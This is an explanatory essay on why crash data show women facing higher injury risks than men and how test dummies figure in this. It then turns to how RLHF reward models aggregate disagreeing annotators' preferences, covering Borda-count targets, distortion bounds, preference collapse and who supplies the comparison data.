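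Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021), in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, tested this on belted drivers in frontal crashes. Women's odds of moderate or worse injury were 3.1 times men's, and their odds of serious or worse injury were 1.9 times men's. They then limited the comparison to crashes in which the front airbag had gone off and a mismatch between two vehicles could not have mattered much. The ratio for moderate or worse injuries fell to 2.23, which removes about two fifths of the excess. For serious injuries other than those to the arms and legs, the odds were practically equal, with a ratio of 0.98. Craig and colleagues quote the 0.98 as if it covered all serious injuries, but it excludes arm and leg injuries, which accounted for most of the remaining difference.

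The IIHS explanation is therefore strong for serious injuries to the head and trunk and weaker for moderate ones. Even the 0.98 estimate has an interval from 0.56 to 1.7, so a substantial difference could remain. Vehicle size also can't explain why women died more often than men in the same car. *Crash data reveal women face 60% higher injury risk than men* (Mundo Quatro Rodas, 2026) reports that researchers at Graz University of Technology found a similar pattern for injuries in Austria, with women at higher risk than men riding in the same vehicle.

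NHTSA's counts suggest that differences between crashes can hide part of the injury gap between women and men as well as create it. Before adjustment, 7.4 per cent of women and 6.2 per cent of men in frontal crashes had a moderate or worse injury, which makes women's odds about 21 per cent higher. Adjustment raised that figure to 46 per cent, probably in part because more of the men were unbelted.

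### Height, seating position and anatomy

NHTSA's results give little support to the idea that women are injured more because many of them are short and short drivers sit closer to the steering wheel. Height was not significantly associated with risk in 86 per cent of the injuries studied. In the other 14 per cent, or 21 models, at least one of three taller groups differed significantly from people under 163 cm. In nearly all of these differences, the taller people unexpectedly had higher odds. In frontal crashes, for example, people over 180 cm had 41 per cent higher odds of death than the shortest group.

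This counts against the idea that women are hurt more simply because they are shorter than the male dummy, but it doesn't rule out an effect of height. The shortest group includes drivers of both 150 cm and 162 cm. More than a third of the heights were filled in from other people, apparently of either sex, which would blur any real pattern. The estimated odds of foot and ankle injuries in frontal crashes do fall with height. They were 29 per cent lower at 170 to 180 cm and 38 per cent lower above 180 cm, though neither difference is statistically significant. How far a driver has to reach for the pedals could plausibly affect the risk of these injuries.

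The crash records don't measure seating position precisely enough to test this. NHTSA also reviewed individual fatal crashes in cars with modern belts and airbags, and judged that factors such as age, stature, belt use and seating position played a part for 32 per cent of the women and 18 per cent of the men. That is a reason to study seating position, but the percentages don't separate it from the other factors.

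Others point to anatomy. In Consumer Reports' *Crash Test Bias*, the injury researcher Kristy Arbogast says that "females are not just smaller versions of males", and the article argues that designers need to consider the material properties of people's bodies as well as their size. Craig and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the gap remained after they adjusted for height and body mass. But the remaining gap could come from any factor they didn't adjust for, including seating position and bone disease. Abrams and Bass point out, however, that osteoporosis is a poor explanation for women's excess deaths, because the excess is largest among young women.

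Men and women also seem to get hurt by different parts of the car. *Comparative Analysis of Male and Female Thoracic Injury and Causation Trends* found that the steering wheel injured men's chests more often, while the seat belt injured women's more often. Men had more lung injuries, but other chest injuries were about equally common in both sexes. These findings fit the earlier calculation of how one belt setting affects large and small people. Equal injury rates also don't show that a restraint suits everyone equally well.

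### Age and body mass

Age makes a much larger difference than sex. The table, based on Craig and colleagues' models, shows how many times higher the odds of injury were in frontal crashes.

| Outcome | Women, compared with men | Aged 65 or over, compared with 13–24 | Body mass index of 30 or more, compared with 18.5–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse injury | 1.46 | 3.07 | 1.30 |
| Serious or worse injury | 1.16 | 4.56 | 1.51 |
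| Death | 0.82 | 8.58 | 1.86 |
| Serious chest injury | 1.19 | 7.54 | 1.54 |
| Moderate or worse foot or ankle injury | 2.28 | 2.40 | 1.88 |

All the figures for age and body mass are significant, but only the first and last figures for women are. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of age, because it compares the oldest group with the youngest, while the sex comparison divides everyone into two groups. Older people are also less likely to survive a given injury. But the odds of injury start rising well before retirement. In all non-rollover crashes combined, people aged 45 to 54 had about twice the odds of a serious or worse injury as people aged 13 to 24.

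The chest results agree with the cadaver tests and support stricter chest limits, like those Euro NCAP bases on a 65-year-old.

About a fifth of the people in the samples had a body mass index of 30 or more. In frontal crashes, they had significantly higher odds than people in the normal range of 16 of the 25 outcomes, twice the number for which women had significantly higher odds than men. People with an index of 25 to 30 hardly differed from those in the normal range.

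The test body plausibly explains part of this. The mid-size male dummy has a body mass index of about 25 and the small female one about 21. A man with an index of 30 who is as tall as the male dummy weighs 92 kg. The belt and airbag that stopped the 78 kg dummy in 30 cm would need about 35 cm to stop him, which is the whole distance to the steering wheel in the earlier example. Obesity can also affect how well someone survives an injury, so the restraints may not account for all the excess deaths.

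### What the choice of dummy can explain

Nobody has measured how much of the injury gap between men and women comes from the crash-test dummies. Prasad and Dalmotas (2026), in *Occupant Sex Equity and Vehicle Safety*, trace much of the recent dispute to Forman and colleagues' study and the press coverage that followed, including the claim that designers had considered only men for four decades. That claim is too strong, because the small female dummy entered US frontal testing in 2003, side testing in 2010 and all the star-rating tests in the 2011 model year.

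The gap in deaths narrowed over the same period, but this doesn't show that the dummy caused the improvement. Belts and airbags also improved, and even cars with early airbags had a smaller gap than cars with none. There is less sign of progress on injuries. Craig and colleagues compared the gap in vehicles before and after the 2009 model year for 36 combinations of injury and crash type. The gap was smaller in the newer vehicles for 21 of them, but only one of those reductions was significant.

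The largest and best-established differences are in injuries that a new dummy would not automatically bring into the ratings. The US star ratings count injuries to the head, neck, chest and thigh, so protecting the ankle doesn't improve a car's rating, whichever dummy is used. Jermakian (2022), in *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy*, thinks a smaller female version of the Hybrid III would probably reveal nothing new about lower-leg and foot injuries, and that researchers first need to understand how they happen. She also notes that the male dummy now weighs about as much as an average American woman. The frontal and side tests don't cover rollovers, where women's excess injuries were most widespread.

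Replacing the male dummy with a female one would therefore probably remove only a small part of the measured difference unless testers also changed which injuries they score and where they set the limits. This judgement is about the average woman, and a heavy or very short driver could gain more from a suitable dummy.

Since 2011, the frontal crash test for the star ratings has used a male dummy in the driver's seat and a small female dummy in the front passenger seat. If the choice of dummy matters much, women's disadvantage should have shrunk more in the passenger seat. Noh and colleagues' figures for 2015–2020 vehicles show the opposite, with women's excess risk of death at 0.5 per cent for drivers and 5.3 per cent for passengers. But each figure has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and the US safety rule requires tests with both dummies in both seats, so the comparison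 currently shows very little.

Data from more crashes would help, though distinguishing an overall excess of 2.9 per cent from zero would take about eleven times as many crashes. For injuries, investigators would need to record height, seat position and change in speed far more often than they do now. Researchers also need to know how much force women's bodies can withstand, and NHTSA is collecting such data for the neck, chest, abdomen, pelvis, shin and ankle. With those limits, engineers could run the same crash with male and female bodies of the same size, then with bodies of different sizes, to separate the effects of anatomy and size.

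## What a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

Chatbot developers derive their target from votes, as Fanger did for office temperatures, but their annotators usually pick the better of two answers instead of using a seven-point scale. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the standard approach to aligning the most advanced models, but say it largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people who disagree. Developers still settle that question when they fit the model, because the fitting procedure amounts to a particular voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral, as An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

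### From two answers to one score

RLHF starts with comparisons. A language model writes two answers to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, often a language model modified to output a single number. The fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing answer *y* over answer *z* depends only on the difference between their scores:

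P(*y* chosen over *z*) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*t*)

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95 per cent. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means minimising

Loss = −Σ log σ(*r*(chosen answer) − *r*(rejected answer))

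over all the comparisons. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

Suppose 80 per cent of annotators prefer *y* to *z*. Widening the gap between the model's scores for *y* and *z* reduces the loss on their choices and increases it on everyone else's. The total loss is smallest when the gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. The gap is the same if every annotator is undecided and picks *y* 80 per cent of the time, so it is impossible to tell from the scores whether annotators disagree or are unsure.

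Finally, the developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers while staying close to the model they started with. They maximise

average score − λ × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Developers use the penalty λ to set how much change they will accept in exchange for a higher score.

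### Why the scores follow the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, the share of comparisons an answer would win against the other candidates on average. This ranking can differ from one by average utility, which is how much each answer is worth to people on average.

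The proof is short in the version that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to any one score makes no difference. Calculus turns this into a condition that holds for every answer *y*:

average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = average over *z* of the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*

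The right-hand side is *y*'s Borda count. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of *r*(*y*) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the condition to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that the data followed the model, but the ranking result doesn't need that assumption.

A reward model is guaranteed to rank answers by their Borda count only if it has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. Real reward models have to score answers no annotator has seen, so the scores of different answers depend on each other. This can break even the basic guarantee that an answer every annotator prefers gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that this happens in some cases when the reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of fixed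 features. The Borda count is therefore best understood as the procedure's target, which a real reward model may miss.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful, and some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who need the grant to afford college.

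The company's sample is skewed, but a representative one might not help. If 30 per cent of all students needed the grant, the other 70 per cent would still outvote them. The votes also don't record how much the information matters to each student, so recruiting more low-income annotators would help only if they became the majority.

In a test on real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public set of comparisons in which annotators judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They relabelled half the data with a language model so that the type of prompt wouldn't reveal which criterion applied. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4 per cent of the prompts, one trained only on helpfulness did so for 52 per cent,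 and one trained on both kinds of judgement did so for 25 per cent. The relabelling makes the conflict sharper than usual, but the result shows that pooling can blur two standards that each make sense separately.

### Three answers and two groups of users

The Borda count and average utility can rank answers differently. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Eighty per cent of users slightly prefer A to B and have no use for C. The other 20 per cent slightly prefer C to B and have no use for A. The table gives the value of each answer to the two groups on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by the share of its comparisons that each answer wins. Someone chooses A over B with probability σ(β × (utility of A − utility of B)), so a higher β means that people's choices follow their utilities more closely.

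| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the 80 per cent | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Utility to the 20 per cent | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Comparisons won, no noise | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Comparisons won, β = 20 | 75% | 56% | 19% |
| Comparisons won, β = 5 | 65% | 68% | 17% |

Suppose 80% of people rank three answers A, B, C, the other 20% rank them C, B, A, and B is a close second for everyone. If people always pick the answer they like better, A beats both B and C by 80 to 20. B beats C by the same margin, so it wins half its comparisons overall. The reward model ranks A first, although B is better on average.

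With β at 5, B ranks first. Majority users now pick A over B only 62 per cent of the time, because they value the two almost equally, while minority users pick B over A 99 per cent of the time. Across all users, A beats B by 50.02 per cent to 49.98. B ranks higher overall because of its comparisons with C, in which minority users pick B 38 per cent of the time because they see little difference between the two. With β at 20, people choose more consistently and A ranks first again. The switch comes at a β of about 6.9.

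Noise in people's choices carries information about how strongly they feel. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences in utility, so when choices are noisy (low β), an answer's share of wins closely tracks its average utility. When β is high, the curve flattens, and a utility difference of 0.9 counts for little more than one of 0.1.

Only this kind of noise helps. If some annotators clicked at random, every answer's share of wins would move towards 50 per cent in the same proportion, and A would still rank first. Developers who clean their data could remove the useful noise along with the rest. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. With enough annotators per pair, this would put A first even when β is 5, because A narrowly wins its comparison with B.

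The ranking also depends on which answers the developers compare. If they add four rewordings of B to the case without noise, and everyone likes each one slightly less than B, then B beats all four every time. Its share of wins rises to 83 per cent, while A's stays at 80. B now ranks first, although nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this could plausibly happen in real data.

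The Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce the votes in this example. If A beats B and B beats C, each by four to one, the model requires A to beat C by sixteen to one, or 94 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 80 per cent. The fitted scores are a compromise of about 0.97 for A, 0 for B and −0.97 for C, which implies that A beats B 73 per cent of the time and beats C 87 per cent. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines when the model can represent a set of preferences and warns that the model's assumption may not hold in practice.

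### When comparisons are enough

The Borda count can rank another answer above the majority's first choice. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues found this in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone. Options above 0.8 were worth twice their number to half the people and nothing to the rest, so their average value still equalled their number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count instead of the average. By that count, an option worth 0.79 to everyone wins 89 per cent of its comparisons, while one worth 1.8 to half the people and 0 to the rest wins only 50 per cent, despite its higher average of 0.9.

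Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the two rankings do agree when people's departures from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer, provided that distribution is not unusual. Annotators who make random slips of about the same size on every answer would meet this condition. The condition fails when some answers divide people more than others, as A does in the example and the Pell Grant does among students.

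Processing the comparisons better can't solve this in general. Suppose *z* is worth 0 to everyone, while *y* is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the other half, an average of 1. In another population, *y* is worth 1 to half the users and −3 to the other half, an average of −1. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, both populations split evenly, so no method that uses only the comparisons can determine which answer is better on average. The developers would need other evidence of how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues mention the time an annotator takes to choose as a possible source.

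### How much utility the comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means in the worst case users get half the average utility they could have had. They assume utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for everyone.

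They proved that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. For people who supply several comparisons, the bound still applies to RLHF and many other methods. When nothing restricts how far the model can move from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this figure. For large β it is also at least about β, or twice the unavoidable amount.

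| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF, free to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 10.0 | 100 |

Gölz and colleagues consider 4.6 a reasonable illustration because, at that value, people choose the worst possible answer over the best in one out of a hundred comparisons. They call the resulting guarantee of 2.34 "quite reasonable" for a worst case.

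The lower bound comes from a population whose pooled votes give no information about which answer is best. Suppose β is 5, and 2.5 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 97.5 per cent value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The small group nearly always votes for the special answer, and the large group votes against it slightly more than half the time, so the pooled votes between it and any other answer split evenly. Votes between any two of the other answers also split evenly, because each user values them equally. Even with unlimited data, a developer could not identify the special answer, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

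### Staying close to a starting model

RLHF can do much worse once the new model has to stay near the starting model. Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Their proof uses an example with three answers, which works as follows when β is 5.

Suppose 97 per cent of users value answer *c* at 1, *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0, while the other 3 per cent value *b* at 1 and the rest at 0. Almost all of the comparisons involve *c*, which is about 150 times as common in the data as *a* or *b*. Against *c*, *b* wins 3.6 per cent of the time, because the small group strongly prefers it, and *a* wins only 3.2 per cent of the time. Most people would choose *a* over *b*, but the two are compared directly too rarely to affect the scores much, so *b* gets a higher score than *a*.

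This would do no harm if the developers could train the model to answer *c*, which has the highest score. But if the starting model almost never produces *c*, and the limit on drift is tight enough to keep it that way, training can only shift probability from *a* to *b*. The average utility of *b* is 0.03 and that of *a* is 0.19, so users get less than a sixth of what they could have had. The gap can be much larger. With β at 10, a utility of 0.1 for *a* among the majority, and *c* about 22,000 times as common in the comparisons as the other answers, a minority of two users in 10,000 is enough to put *b* ahead, even though the average utility of *a* is about 500 times that of *b*.

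Gölz and colleagues showed that the distortion can grow without limit, even for a fixed β, if developers don't choose the two answers in each pair independently. Their results also apply to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The three-answer example depends on a large mismatch, since annotators mostly judged an answer that the starting model hardly ever gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues found in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. They analysed a version of RLHF that caps the scores. If the compared answers come from the starting model, this version's distortion is proportional to β, which is the best any method can do up to a constant factor. Otherwise the distortion also grows with the logarithm of the mismatch. An answer 1,000 times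 as common in the comparisons as in the starting model's output contributes a factor of about 7, before any constants. Developers can therefore avoid much of the risk by having annotators compare answers from the model they are about to train, rather than reusing old comparisons from a very different model.

### Worst cases and ordinary data

These bounds describe populations that mathematicians constructed to make a method fail, and they don't measure how much utility a typical chatbot loses. In the A/B/C example with β at 20, RLHF picks A, which gives an average utility of 0.8 when 0.9 was possible. The best possible average is 1.125 times what RLHF achieves, while the unavoidable worst-case ratio for that β is 10.

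A ratio can also be large when the difference in utility is small. In the population behind the lower bound, the special answer has an average utility of 0.025 and the others 0.010. The ratio is 2.5, but the difference is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. A large distortion matters more when the best answer would have been worth a lot to many people.

Few measurements use human data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and used other ratings to measure the utility of the result. They tested Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF that also gives everyone the same output. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, so it got roughly 78 per cent of the utility of the best single choice for that group, a noticeable but not severe loss. But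 choosing among four coffees is far simpler than producing open-ended text, and Nash learning has better guarantees than RLHF.

The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences. That seems fair for average usefulness, which is all that distortion measures. It is less reassuring for minorities, because distortion can be low even when a minority gets no use from the product. In the A/B/C example, where distortion is 1.125, the 80 per cent gain 0.1 each by getting A instead of B, while the 20 per cent lose 0.9 each and are left with nothing.

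Using the same β for everyone is another simplification. Some people may choose more erratically than others with equally strong preferences, whether because of fatigue, an unfamiliar language or a badly worded question. Their votes will then look like those of people who hardly care, and the reward model will give less weight to their wishes.

### From a modest majority to a near-uniform output

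The final stage of training can turn a small lead in the scores into an overwhelming one. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the result for two answers. In the optimal model, the probability of each answer is proportional to

(its probability in the starting model) × (the share of people who prefer it)^(1/λ)

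Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set the penalty λ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the model gives the majority's answer if the starting model gives both answers equally often.

| Share who prefer the answer | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
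| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

At a penalty of 0.1, the optimal model gives the answer preferred by an 80 per cent majority all but about once in a million times. A small penalty also magnifies errors in the scores. In the A/B/C example with β at 5, B's score is about 0.11 points higher than A's. The optimal model gives B about 75 per cent of the time at a penalty of 0.1 and 99.998 per cent of the time at 0.01. At the lower penalty, a fitting error of just over a tenth of a point could therefore reverse the output almost completely.

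A higher penalty, λ, limits this but keeps more of the starting model's bias. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer an answer that the starting model gives only 1 per cent of the time. Training raises that share to just 4 per cent with λ at 1, but to 99.99 per cent with λ at 0.1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse", in which a lopsided starting model causes the trained model's answers to leave out a minority view altogether. The final model matches the population's 80/20 split only if λ is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often.

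The formula describes training that reaches its optimum, and real training may stop earlier. But there is evidence of the same tendency in practice. Slocum and colleagues trained a small language model with DPO and had it write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model often gave the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient. Annotators probably didn't have strong views about the name, so a slight lead in the scores may have been enough to make the model repeat it.

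A near-uniform output is not always a mistake, because it can satisfy more users than a varied one. If 80 per cent of users want one answer and 20 per cent want the other, a model that always gives the majority's answer satisfies 80 per cent of them. A model that gives each answer in proportion to its support satisfies 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. As with the median thermostat setting, the total is better but all the error falls on the minority, whose chance of getting the answer they want drops from 20 per cent to zero.

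Amplifying the majority is also useful when the disagreement is accidental. Annotators disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for training, and researchers think much of this was random error. A model that reproduced these errors in proportion would be worse for everyone. Slocum and colleagues found that their method, which lets developers control the variety of outputs separately, worked best at a setting between ordinary RLHF and exact proportionality.

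## Whose preferences reward models and their data leave out

A reward model can learn only from the comparisons that developers collect. Before fitting the model, developers have to generate answers, recruit people to compare them and decide how to handle disagreements. Each of these steps can leave out some users' preferences, whatever voting rule developers use afterwards.

### Answers that annotators never see

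Annotators can't choose a kind of answer that the language model never writes, just as office staff who want 25 °C can't vote for it if the options stop at 22.5 °C.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured how narrow the choice is. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as requests for writing help or travel tips, and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers, two at opposite ends of a scale of values and one balanced. The fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, where most of the researchers worked.

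The analysis uses two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, such as religious belief, to secular-rational ones. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, a traditional answer might be to wish them strength from their faith, and a secular one to say that healing takes time. The second scale runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. An answer at the secular or self-expressive end counts as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and one at the other end as 0. A person's score on each scale is the average of their choices. Scores clustered around the middle, but every country had many people in each of the four corners formed by the two scales.

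Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same requests in English and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell. Nearly all the models' scores were in the secular and self-expressive corner, and these matched only 41 per cent of people's scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

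The 41 per cent is the share of people who scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models, so it does not mean that the other 59 per cent dislike the models' answers. People also chose from prepared answers, while the models wrote freely. The main analysis leaves out every time someone picked Llama's default answer, although those choices are the most direct evidence that people like what models already write. The figure is good evidence that the models' answers are alike, but much weaker evidence that users are unhappy with them.

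The similarity matters more when developers collect votes, because they typically show annotators at most four answers at a time. Zhang and colleagues write that 60 to 80 per cent of such sets contained no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one. Their averages across models look slightly worse, with 85 per cent of sets lacking a traditional answer and 70 per cent lacking a survival-oriented one.

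Generating more answers is an inefficient fix. If 15 per cent of four-answer sets include a traditional answer, about 4 per cent of single answers are traditional, and a developer would need at least 23 answers for a 60 per cent chance of getting one. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help either, since answers can differ in wording but express the same values.

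As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. To do this, they asked a single model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30 to 53 per cent, though the instruction mentions neither.

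They also tested whether the new sets make preferences easier to learn. They paired prompts from an earlier dataset, PRISM, with answers sampled independently from one model, with PRISM's original answers from 21 models, or with negatively correlated answers, which they got from one model by changing one instruction. GPT-4o acted as annotator, always preferring the answer closer to a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. After fine-tuning on either of the first two sets, the models expressed the chosen value hardly more than before. After fine-tuning on the negatively correlated set, they beat the original model in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

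The experiment shows that the answers on offer limited what the model could learn in training. But its annotator had a single fixed value and also marked the results, whereas real annotators want different things. The target for a standard reward model fitted to their mixed votes would still be the Borda ranking, so the answer traditional users prefer could be offered and still not rank first. A model asked for "diverse values" may also write caricatures that people who hold those values would not choose.

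### Who does the comparing

The large laboratories publish little about their annotators. One of the few figures is for HH, a set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. According to Zhang and colleagues, 115 people made its 169,352 comparisons, an average of nearly 1,500 each. Companies may well use larger and more varied pools now, but outsiders can't check. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports that preference data has often come from crowdworkers, people in the technology industry and university students.

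PRISM was an attempt to collect preferences from a more representative group. Its 1,500 participants, who included census-matched samples from the US and UK, each talked to several language models and compared their answers. But all of them were English-speaking crowdworkers, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that the dataset has little coverage of the Global South. Zhang and colleagues then used their own sampling method to collect a larger dataset, Community Alignment, in the five countries they had surveyed.

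| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 (US and UK) | 2,215 (five countries) |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters because developers can't tell whether people disagree about an answer if only one person has judged it. In Community Alignment, annotators also explained 44 per cent of their choices in words, which could help developers find out why annotators disagreed.

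PRISM's participants also described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 49 per cent asked for truthfulness, the only quality that more than a quarter of participants wanted. But they meant different things by it. Some meant expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question, and others wanted unpopular views. About 15 per cent of all participants mentioned human-like behaviour, of whom 57 per cent wanted it and 33 per cent did not.

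Many people also distinguished between what a model should do by default and on request, which a choice between two answers cannot record. The replies averaged only 40 words, so someone who didn't mention a quality may still care about it. Two people coded the replies independently and agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Training on one group's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it matters who does the rating. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers for five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering, so raters had more to object to than they would in an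 ordinary chatbot's answers.

Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. People aged 51 to 60 found the answers 41 per cent less helpful than younger people did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, which normally estimates the odds of giving a higher rating, so they are probably not differences in average scores.

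Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models separately on each group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between White and Black participants' ratings was similar. The make-up of an annotator pool therefore affects the trained model, though the effect was small in this experiment.

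Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the scores, so they measure how well each trained model meets one judge's standard of emotional awareness. They don't establish that White or liberal raters produce better models. A Black or conservative user might prefer the lower-scoring model, but the experiment did not test this.

How Ali and colleagues handled disagreement made a bigger difference than the choice of group. The table shows how much toxicity fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an untrained model.

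| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement is a useful signal, because keeping every rating worked 53 per cent better than majority voting. The amount of data explains some of the differences in the table. Raters disagreed about some 85 per cent of the 1,761 answers, so the last version had only about 260 to learn from. But averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it gave the model no more answers than the other versions with one rating per answer. The benefit may therefore come mainly from recording how strongly people object, which an average partly preserves and a majority vote discards. A five-point scale also worked better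 than a yes-or-no question, with a fall of 0.242 compared with 0.198.

### What finished reward models favour

Researchers can also test a finished reward model without knowing who supplied its data. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, converted the models' scores for the options into percentages, and compared these with how 60 demographic groups had answered.

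How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was fairly stable across models. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.3 for ethnic groups. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. They also matched people with incomes under $30,000 relatively well, but matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views relatively poorly.

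These results are surprising given the secular, self-expressive lean that Zhang and colleagues found, and the method may partly explain them. A reward model that favoured none of a question's four options would give each 25 per cent. On Yang's measure for ordered options, its match with a group that splits 30/30/20/20 would be 0.93, but its match with a group that splits 70/10/10/10 would be only 0.70. A group whose members disagree can therefore look well represented by a model that has learned nothing about their opinions. If several of the models had learned little, this would also help keep the order of the groups stable.

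Yang then tried to steer the reward models by adding a description of a person to the prompt, such as "I was born as a female". Three ways of doing this had only small effects, and most models matched that person's group better without the description. In tests of stereotyping, the models differed widely, but all did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups.

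Yang gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and the reward models are much older than those developers use in late 2026. A newer model that follows written instructions better might respond differently to steering.

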